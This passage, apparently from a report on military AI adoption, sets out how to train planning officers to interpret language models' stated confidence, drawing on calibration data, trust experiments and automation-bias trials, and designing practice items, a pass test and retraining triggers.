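answers, where *s* is the stated confidence and *a* the actual accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Actual accuracy | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | about 140 |
| 90% | 80% | about 85 |
| 90% | 70% | about 25 |

The 140 answers must all be of one type and at one level of confidence, each must be marked right or wrong, and the operator has to remember every one. An officer who asks a model ten questions a day, and gets a third of the answers at that level of confidence, would need about six weeks to collect them.

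The worst overconfidence takes fewer marked answers to detect. In GPT-5.6 Sol's top band, confidence is 98.4% but only 81% of answers are right, so 15 marked answers would usually include two or more mistakes. If that confidence were accurate, this would happen only about 2% of the time.

When a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy by about ten points, telling officers the size of the gap has a large advantage over letting them discover it through practice. A reliability table pools the answers to hundreds of questions, far more than one officer will see marked during a course. The staff should measure the gap and tell officers the result. If an instructor relies on practice to reveal it, some officers will see the model do unusually well by chance and others unusually badly, so they will leave the same course with different beliefs about it.

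### What a few confident mistakes do to trust

Practice also carries a risk, because people may remember a burst of mistakes long after it stops being relevant. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a betting game. Participants saw a question, an AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to ten cents on their judgement. They then found out whether they had won. The questions were about invented facts so that nobody could look up the answers.

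In the control group, the AI was consistently right about 70% of the time across all 60 questions, with higher confidence on its right answers. Another group saw ten questions like these, then five that the AI answered wrongly with 70 to 100% confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. After the five confident errors, participants bet less for the rest of the game. Their average bet was about 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and they judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%.

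A third group saw five correct answers given with very low confidence. This damaged trust less than the confident errors did, but participants still earned less afterwards than the control group, at 4.2 cents per question compared with 5.2. The group that saw confident errors earned 4.0.

A further experiment varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet, to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judged correctly, to question 40 | Judged correctly, after question 40 | Earned from question 19 |
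|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

After five errors, people's judgement eventually recovered almost completely, to 90% compared with 92% for those who had seen none. They could again tell which answers were right, but they remained less willing to bet money on that judgement. The equivalent in a headquarters would be an officer who rightly believes an answer but still spends an hour confirming it.

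If a model is consistently overconfident, officers should discount its confidence figures. Participants in the game, however, lost money because they stayed cautious after the confident errors stopped. A course can create the same situation if the instructor opens with the model's five worst answers, which are memorable but unrepresentative. Practice questions drawn at random from the test set would show officers mistakes about as often as they will encounter them at work.

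Distrust also spread from one type of question to another. When the confident errors came only in mathematics questions, or only in trivia, average bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Participants distinguished between the two, but not enough. Officers who have watched a model fail at guessing enemy intentions may therefore start to reject its answers about what an order says, where it could be much more reliable. Practice on each type of task, with the type shown on the screen, should help them judge the model separately on each, although Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants could also see the type and still generalised.

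### General AI training is not enough

Many organisations will already have trained their staff to use language models. This training may cover how models work, how to write prompts and why to check the output. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half the doctors and left all six unaltered for the rest.

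Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 20. That difference is averaged over all six cases. If the three sound recommendations worked equally well for both groups, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. The doctors were free to ignore the model, but about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

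All the doctors in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped; untrained doctors might have done even worse. But it does show that doctors still relied on the model too much after 20 hours of general instruction. The course description includes nothing about how often the model was wrong on cases like these, and the recommendations came with no cues about which ones to doubt. It is hard to "evaluate the output critically" when every answer looks equally sound and there are about 12 minutes for each case.

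A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave that kind of information to half of its 72 AI-trained doctors. All 72 worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. The informed half learned the model's accuracy on a benchmark and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

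This is the most encouraging result for anyone who plans to combine training with a cue, but it provides little evidence about a model's own stated confidence, because the ratings were averaged across three models of different families. Another model may well detect an error that a researcher planted more easily than one that models tend to make themselves. The doctors also got the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain. The benchmark figure seems less likely to be the cause, since it was the same for every case and couldn't have helped them identify which three to doubt.

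### What to tell and what to practise

Telling officers about miscalibration and having them practice make up for each other's weaknesses. A reliability table gives officers a better estimate of the model's accuracy than they could work out from their own experience, but Li and colleagues found that people can overreact to learning that a figure is wrong. With practice, officers can learn how much the correction should change what they do.

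The Berlin students with the four-stage alarm had both instruction and practice, and they used its colours well. But their alarm didn't show a misleading percentage, and none of the experiments described here compared instruction, practice and a combination of the two on the same overconfident model.

Instructors who disclose the miscalibration should say how large it is, because officers told only that "this model is overconfident" have to guess. They should also explain that poor calibration doesn't make the answers less accurate. For look-up questions, the briefing might be: "The model marked 81 answers 90% or higher, and 72 of them were right. Officers who answered the same questions without it got 70% right. So its answers are good, but about one in nine of those it marks 90% or higher is wrong." (The 81 and 72 are Claude Fable 5's results with the full folder, and the officers' 70%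 is invented.) Li and colleagues' participants seem to have treated miscalibrated confidence as evidence of bad answers, and the comparison with unaided officers is meant to prevent that mistake. Nobody has yet tested whether this wording does so.

To practice, operators need feedback on whether their answers were right, which ordinary work seldom provides. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy within a few rounds when they learned the right answer after each one. According to the paper, such feedback may come late or never outside the laboratory. An officer may learn within a day whether a fuel figure was right, but not whether an assessment of the enemy's intentions was right, particularly if the plan changed because of it. Instructors will therefore have to take most practice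 questions from past exercises with known answers, and they can't assume that officers will learn the rest on the job.

An instructor also needs to find out why an officer hasn't improved. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail. The person's stated belief about the AI may not change, it may change in the right direction but too little, or it may change while the person relies on the AI as before. To tell these apart, the instructor can ask each officer, before and after practice, how many of 100 answers marked 90% confident they expect to be right, and compare the replies with what the officer does with such answers.

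An officer who still expects 90 needs to see the table again, along with more marked answers. An officer who now expects 70 but uses every answer unchecked needs a rule for acting on that knowledge, such as which answers to check against the source. Li and colleagues' results suggest that an officer may also expect 70 and stop using the model. This officer needs to compare the model's results with their own on the same questions.

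If the test shows that a model's high-confidence answers are wrong more often than its low-confidence ones, the headquarters should reverse the confidence figure in software or take it off the screen, rather than train officers to reverse it themselves. In Li and Steyvers' study, 44% of participants couldn't learn to reverse a nearly perfect cue in 50 trials with immediate feedback.

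## Building and testing a course for a military planning staff

A course on confidence cues has to start with the models the staff already uses. In the US military, these are mostly commercial. In December 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a website where service members, civilians and contractors can use language models for unclassified work. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September 2026 about 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the site, and about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later, gives a higher official figure.

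The site began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August. According to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the department's announcement lists planning and logistics among the uses of its ChatGPT version. One official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) prefers Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text. An officer with the same habits would see confidence figures from both models and would need a separate reliability table for each.

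Classified networks have their own systems, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Marine Corps widened access to Maven on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

Some planning staffs have used AI for much more than searching and drafting. At a training centre in Louisiana, an Army brigade staff talked through an operation for twenty minutes, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft operations order, according to three of the brigade's officers writing for the Modern War Institute. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes how the Army's Command and General Staff College tried language models in wargames that compare courses of action. In War on the Rocks, a teacher and a graduate of the Marine Command and Staff College explain how the college gave a few students a language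 model in four planning exercises.

### What official training teaches about errors

Official guidance tells users to verify everything. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) requires Marines to check any GenAI.mil output before using it for official purposes and makes them accountable for the result. Earlier Marine Corps guidance told users to "distrust and verify all outputs". At GenAI.mil's launch, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) noted that the tool also reminds users to double-check its answers.

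The training is short and general. The Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) requires all Marines to take a 45-minute online course by 31 December 2026. The course aims to build awareness rather than technical skill, and the Corps plans intermediate and advanced courses for the 2027 fiscal year. GenAI.mil users must also train in rules of behaviour, data security and spotting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a briefing by a defence standards official. Olness advises users to check the model's citations against the original documents and its summaries against the raw data.

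Neither the Marine notice on GenAI.mil nor Olness's briefing gives an error rate or explains how to read a model's stated confidence. Semper Admin's *Practical AI Use for Marines*, a guidance page on a government website, comes closest by listing "confident-sounding but wrong responses" among the errors to catch. The Department of War said its launch training was meant to make people confident in using AI, which is a different skill from knowing when to doubt an answer.

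A rule to verify everything establishes who is responsible, but it doesn't help an officer who has two hours to check forty answers. The amount of output can also grow faster than the time available to check it. In one Army staff exercise, intelligence summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages averaged 20 once the staff used a model, according to Small Wars Journal. Officers with that much to read will check some parts thoroughly and skim others, even when told to verify everything.

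A course on confidence cues can teach Marine planners to make better choices about how to check AI answers, but it can't override the rule that they check every one. A high-confidence band can only mean that other answers should be checked first, or that a quick look at the cited paragraph is enough where a doubtful answer would need a full recalculation.

### Sorting questions by when the answer arrives

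Before writing any exercises, the instructor should list the questions the staff asks the model and sort them by when somebody will know the right answer.

| Group | Examples | When the answer arrives | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Road distance, fuel for a 200 km move, what a manual requires | At once, from a map, a calculation or the text | Practice with feedback after each item |
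| Exercise | How long the crossing will take, where the opposing force will attack | After the exercise | Practice on logged answers from past exercises |
| Unanswerable | What the enemy would have done if the brigade had gone north | Never | A fixed rule, with no scoring |

Practice with feedback works for the immediate and exercise questions because each answer eventually turns out right or wrong, and people learn by comparing that result with what they expected. Unanswerable questions have no such result. If an instructor marks them anyway, perhaps by asking an experienced colonel, the class learns to predict the colonel's judgment. That may be worth learning, but it doesn't show them what the model's "80%" means.

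For exercise questions, the staff has to record the model's answer, its confidence and the documents it was given before the event happens, because nobody can reconstruct them reliably afterwards. The Army staff with the 20-page summaries also had its model project the enemy's order of march, tempo and objectives five days ahead. Exercise controllers usually have the opposing force's plan, so they could score such a projection line by line. But the score would measure how well the model predicts an opposing force played by colleagues who may have read the same manuals, and a real enemy could be much harder to predict.

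A question can also change groups when the brigade acts on the model's forecast. Suppose the model gives 85% confidence that the opposing force will attack in the north, the brigade moves its reserve there, and the attack comes in the south. The model may have been wrong, or the opposing force may have seen the reserve move and changed its plan. Unless the controllers know which happened, the staff should leave the item out. Keeping only the cases where the plan stayed the same could also skew the results, because those cases may be easier.

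For unanswerable questions, the course should teach officers to disregard the model's confidence figure and treat its answer as one possibility to plan against:

1. **Leave the number out.** Nobody has measured what "80%" means for such a question, so it shouldn't appear in a briefing to the commander.
2. **Look for parts that someone can check.** "The enemy would have crossed at the southern ford" depends on whether the ford was passable and whether the enemy had bridging equipment nearby. Both are immediate questions if the staff has the reports.
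3. **Ask what happens if the answer is wrong.** If the plan fails whenever the enemy does something else, the staff needs another plan, however confident the model is.

Semper Admin gives similar advice, recommending conventional methods for high-stakes, urgent work that nobody has the capacity to verify. An officer can still ask the model for enemy options that the staff has overlooked, since a list of options can be useful without being a forecast.

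### Turning real outputs into practice items

Each practice item should use an answer that the fielded model gave, with its original wording and confidence figure. If instructors invent wrong answers, they also have to invent the confidence figures, and trainees learn the instructors' guesses about how sure the model sounds when it is wrong. Invented errors may also be of the wrong kind. One Army doctrine writer told Task & Purpose that the error doctrine writers see most often is a made-up source, such as a 1994 article by a "Colonel Jones" that never existed. An instructor who didn't know this might build the course around arithmetic errors.

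The staff will already have a stock of marked answers from measuring the model. It should divide them into one set for calculating the reliability table, one for practice and one for the pass test. Questions about the same order or the same unit should stay in one set. Otherwise a trainee who learned a bridge's load limit in practice would recognise it in the test and not need the confidence cue.

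A finished item contains the question, the documents, the model's answer and confidence, the right answer with its source, and the time a check takes. Looking up a paragraph number takes a minute and recalculating a fuel estimate may take twenty, so trainees can't learn to use their checking time well if checks in the course take no time.

The items have to come from the network where the staff will use the model. The Marine Corps does not allow classified information on GenAI.mil, and suppliers and set-ups differ between networks. Items made with ChatGPT on GenAI.mil would therefore prepare officers who use Maven poorly, even if both systems list "ChatGPT" in their menus.

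### Showing errors at their natural rate or more often

If practice items are a random sample, some trainees will see few or no errors made with high confidence. In Sánchez's document test, 9 of Claude Fable 5's 118 answers were wrong despite a confidence of 90 or more. At that rate, about one trainee in five would see no such errors in 20 random items, and one in 25 would see none in 40. If a model made such an error only once in 50 answers, a third of trainees would see none in 50 items.

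Some evidence supports deliberately exposing trainees to failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might. Those who had seen failures were later less complacent. They checked more of the information needed to confirm a diagnosis before acting on it, but still not all of it. The aid gave no confidence figure, so the study doesn't show how seeing failures would change the way people read one.

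With a confidence figure on the screen, extra errors have a side effect. Let *q* be the share of answers in a band that are wrong in daily work. If the instructor picks wrong answers *k* times as readily as right ones, the share wrong in practice is

$$q_{\text{practice}} = \frac{kq}{kq + (1-q)}$$

Suppose that a model's answers marked 90 or above are right 90% of the time, and its other answers 60% of the time (both figures are invented). Trainees would see the following:

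| Practice set | 90 and above: share right | Below 90: share right |
|---|---|---|
| Natural rate | 90% | 60% |
| All errors three times as often | 75% | 33% |
| Only confident errors, three times as often | 75% | 60% |
| Only confident errors, nine times as often | 50% | 60% |

A trainee who learns that answers in a confidence band are right 75% of the time, when the true figure is 90%, will check too much. If one wrong answer is as bad as five checks, checking the whole band seems worthwhile at 75%. At 90%, it takes an average of ten checks to catch one error, twice as many as catching it is worth. The last row is worse because accuracy appears to fall as stated confidence rises, so trainees who learn from feedback would come to trust the model more when it reports less confidence.

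Adding errors evenly across all bands does less damage. It divides the odds that an answer is right by the same factor, *k*, in every band, which leaves the order of the bands and the AUROC unchanged. In terms of Li and Steyvers' two numbers, trainees would learn the right sensitivity to confidence but a baseline trust that is too low by ln *k*, or about 1.1 when *k* is 3. An instructor can correct for this by multiplying the odds by *k*. If a band is right 75% of the time in training, its odds are 3 to 1, and multiplying by 3 gives 9 to 1, or 90%. But it seems optimistic to expect officers to do this in their heads after an afternoon of seeing the model make errors.

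It is safer to teach trainees how to spot errors separately from what the confidence figures mean. The course can open with a short drill on about ten wrong answers mixed with a few right ones, with the confidence figures removed so that trainees don't learn a false meaning for "90%". The instructor tells the class that the drill contains far more errors than usual and that its purpose is to learn what errors look like and how to find them. A longer block follows, with the figures restored and the errors at their natural rate.

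The longer block should come last, and the drill should be small, because failures affect people more than successes do. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a US Army Research Laboratory position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, cites evidence for this and adds that trust tends to lag behind changes in a system's reliability. Consistent with this, players in the study by Dhuliawala and colleagues kept betting cautiously long after a run of confident errors had ended. Splitting the training into a drill and a longer block is a reasonable inference from these findings, but it has not been tested.

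### Rating their own certainty first

Officers bring their own confidence to each question, and it may be as badly calibrated as the model's. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a set of slides for a defence conference, uses a definition of misplaced trust by Okamura and Yamada that shows why this matters. It compares the system's accuracy, *P*<sub>auto</sub>, the user's own accuracy, *P*<sub>man</sub>, and the user's estimate of the system's accuracy, *P*<sub>trust</sub>:

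$$\text{over-trust: } P_{\text{trust}} > P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}} \qquad \text{under-trust: } P_{\text{trust}} < P_{\text{man}} < P_{\text{auto}}$$

If a model is right 80% of the time and an officer 70%, the officer under-trusts the model by believing that it is right only 60% of the time. An officer who correctly puts the model at 80% but mistakenly puts their own accuracy at 90% will reject the same good answers. The inequalities don't capture this second error because they have no term for what people believe about themselves. More lessons on the model's reliability table wouldn't help this officer.

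In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested ways to correct people's confidence in their own judgement. In the first of three studies, people predicted incomes, rated how sure they were, saw an AI's recommendation and then decided. Those whose confidence didn't match their accuracy relied on the AI less appropriately. The second study left the AI out and compared three exercises: considering why the opposite answer might be true, thinking of a prediction as a bet, and getting feedback on how well confidence matched results.

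Considering the opposite and getting feedback both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. People found considering the opposite more tiring and liked it less, so feedback is the better choice for a long course. When Ma and colleagues brought the AI back in the third study, people whose own confidence had been corrected rejected fewer of its right answers and performed better, but they accepted its wrong answers about as often as before.

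This exercise therefore complements the failure drill. Li and colleagues' participants began rejecting right answers once they knew that the AI was overconfident, and self-confidence training seems to reduce that kind of error. The drill and the rules on what to check address over-reliance. Nobody has yet combined these methods in one experiment, and predicting a stranger's income is very different from planning a river crossing.

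In the course, each practice item could run like this:

1. The officer reads the question and the documents, then writes down an answer and a certainty from 0 to 100.
2. The model's answer and confidence appear.
3. The officer uses, checks or rejects the model's answer and writes down a new certainty.
4. The right answer appears.

After about 40 items, the instructor gives each officer two reliability tables, one for the model and one for the officer. Even a small table can show a large error. If an officer was 90% sure of 12 answers and got 8 right, the 95% confidence interval for the officer's accuracy is 39 to 86%, which doesn't include 90%. Marusich and colleagues also recommend asking for certainty both before and after people see the AI's output. If an officer's certainty rises from 60 to 90% whenever the model agrees, the instructor can check how many of those answers were right to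 see whether the increase was justified.

In daily work, answering before seeing the model's recommendation could use up most of the time the model saves. Marusich and colleagues cite a study in which techniques like this helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. A headquarters might require staff to answer first throughout the course, but afterwards only for decisions that would be hard to reverse.

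### A pass test with 60 unseen items

The test should measure officers' decisions rather than how much they say they trust the model. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies and found only one that deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next. In that study, people's reported trust fell more than their reliance on the AI. An officer could therefore finish a course more sceptical of the model and still accept the same wrong answers as before.

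In this example, which uses invented figures, the test has 60 look-up questions drawn at random from the set the staff kept back. The model gave 40 answers a confidence score of 90 or above, and 36 of those are right. It gave the other 20 lower scores, and 11 of those are right. That makes 13 wrong answers, 4 of them scored 90 or above. Officers skim every answer but have time to check only 20 fully, and a full check always shows whether the answer is right. They get no feedback until everyone has finished.

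The officers have learned to spend their full checks on answers marked below 90. The table compares three of them with someone who follows that rule perfectly and someone who ignores the cue, checks 20 answers at random and accepts the rest:

| | Wrong accepted, 90 and above (of 4) | Right rejected, below 90 (of 11) | Wrong accepted, below 90 (of 9) | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cue (average) | 2.7 | 0 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
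| Follows the rule perfectly | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Officer A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Officer B | 2 | 11 | 0 | 13 |
| Officer C | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

None of them rejected a right answer marked 90 or above, so the last column is the sum of the other three.

A person who follows the rule perfectly will still accept every confident error, the failure that looks most serious, because the cue gives no warning of these errors and the rule directs checks to other answers. It is therefore unfair to require a low score in this column from an individual. The column is useful as an estimate of what the whole staff will miss, here about 1 answer in 15. If the commander can't accept that rate, the staff needs more time for checking or a better cue, because training can't substitute for either.

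Officer B rejected every answer marked below 90 without opening a source, and used the checks on the confident answers. B has learned to read low confidence as "wrong", although more than half of those answers were right, and did worse than someone who ignored the cue. B would look careful in an ordinary test that counted only the wrong answers an officer accepted. Officer C's results are consistent with ignoring the confidence figures. C may not believe the reliability table, or may have worked down the list in order. A short conversation should show which.

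The pass mark should be hard to reach by luck. An officer who checked 20 answers at random would make five or fewer wrong decisions about 2% of the time, and six or fewer about 8%. With a pass mark of five, officer A passes, but an officer who followed the rule and slipped twice would fail. With a mark of six, that officer would pass, but so would a few more people who ignored the cue. Six seems reasonable for most staffs, provided that anyone close to the pass mark can take a second test with new items.

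An officer who knows the subject well may spot errors without looking at the confidence figures, and so pass without having learned anything from the course. That officer is still safe to employ. To find out whether the course works, though, the headquarters has to compare groups. It could divide 60 officers at random into three groups of 20 and give them all the same test under different conditions:

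| Group | When tested | Confidence figures | Average wrong decisions (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the course | Shown | 9.0 |
| 2 | After the course | Shown | 6.2 |
| 3 | After the course | Hidden | 8.3 |

If individual scores typically vary by about two decisions either way, each difference between groups has a margin of error of about 1.3. Officers tested after the course with the confidence figures shown made 2.8 fewer wrong decisions than those tested before it, so the course helped. They also made 2.1 fewer than trained officers who couldn't see the figures, so the figures contributed to the result. If both trained groups had averaged 6.2 wrong decisions, the course would have taught people to check well in general, and the headquarters could have removed the figures from the screen and kept the course.

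The test contains only four confident errors, and a different four might be easier or harder to notice. The margin of 1.3 doesn't account for that variation, so the next class should get new items. A small headquarters that never has 60 officers at once can combine results from several classes, as long as the model stays the same.

### When to measure again and retrain

In September 2026 the Pentagon was close to removing Anthropic's models from all its classified systems after a contract dispute. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Maven had switched months earlier and that its users were working with newer versions of ChatGPT and with Grok. The official in charge, Emil Michael, wants several suppliers because the leading model changes every month or so. This may well give staffs better models, but a correction they learn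 for one model may be wrong for the model they are using six months later.

Suppose a staff learned on Claude Fable 5 to check every answer with a stated confidence below 90, and the supplier then switched to GPT-5.6 Sol, which marks nearly everything 90 or above. Sánchez's figures suggest that the same rule would then miss 22 errors in about 120 answers, instead of 9. The officers would probably be pleased that the new model seemed to need so little checking.

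An outdated correction can do harm even when the new model is better. For example, officers who are right 80% of the time on their own might use a model whose "90%" answers are right 70% of the time (invented figures again). They learn, correctly, to keep their own answer when the two disagree. Then an update raises the accuracy of the "90%" answers to 95%. Officers who still read "90%" as 70% will keep their own answers and be wrong 20 times in 100, when the model would have been wrong 5 times, so their training now causes 15 extra errors per 100 answers. Correction software would cause the same problem less visibly, by showing "70%" beside answers that are right 95% of the time.

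People are unlikely to notice such a change quickly by themselves, given the lag in trust that Marusich and colleagues describe. The headquarters therefore needs fixed triggers:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New model, version or supplier | Every task type |
| New prompt, reasoning mode or agent | Every task type that uses it |
| New source of documents or data | Every task type that draws on it |
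| New task type | That type, before anyone uses its confidence figures |
| Spot checks find more errors than the table predicts | The affected band and task type |

Some of these changes are easy to miss. Grok on GenAI.mil has automatic, fast and expert modes, and an officer can change how much the model reasons without thinking of it as a new system. Personnel had built about 100,000 agents on the site by April, according to Harper. An agent is an assistant with its own standing instructions, so in principle each one needs its own reliability table. A staff can test only a handful, which is a good reason to approve a few agents for planning and tell officers to disregard confidence figures from the rest.

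A new data source can introduce new kinds of errors as well as change the error rate. Olness describes connecting GenAI.mil to the War Data Platform, the department's store of logistics, finance and personnel data. The model could then attribute a part's failures to a technical standard when the real cause was a supply problem. A reliability table based on document-reading tasks would not show how often that happens.

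If the staff has kept its questions and answer key, retesting mostly means running the questions on the new version and marking the replies. The staff can first do a quick check of one confidence band. About 40 answers give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 75%. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% would take more than 300, so a quick check that finds no drop rules out only a large one. Until the full results are in, officers should go back to choosing their checks by task type and consequences.

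If a new table leaves the response for every band unchanged, a short notice with the new figures is enough. If a response changes, for instance because answers marked 90 or above now need a full check, officers should practise on outputs from the new model and retake the pass test. They need the practice because they have to unlearn a habit as well as learn a rule. Newly posted officers need the whole course even if the model hasn't changed. This includes those who passed a similar course elsewhere, since their last headquarters may have taught them a different meaning for the same "90%".
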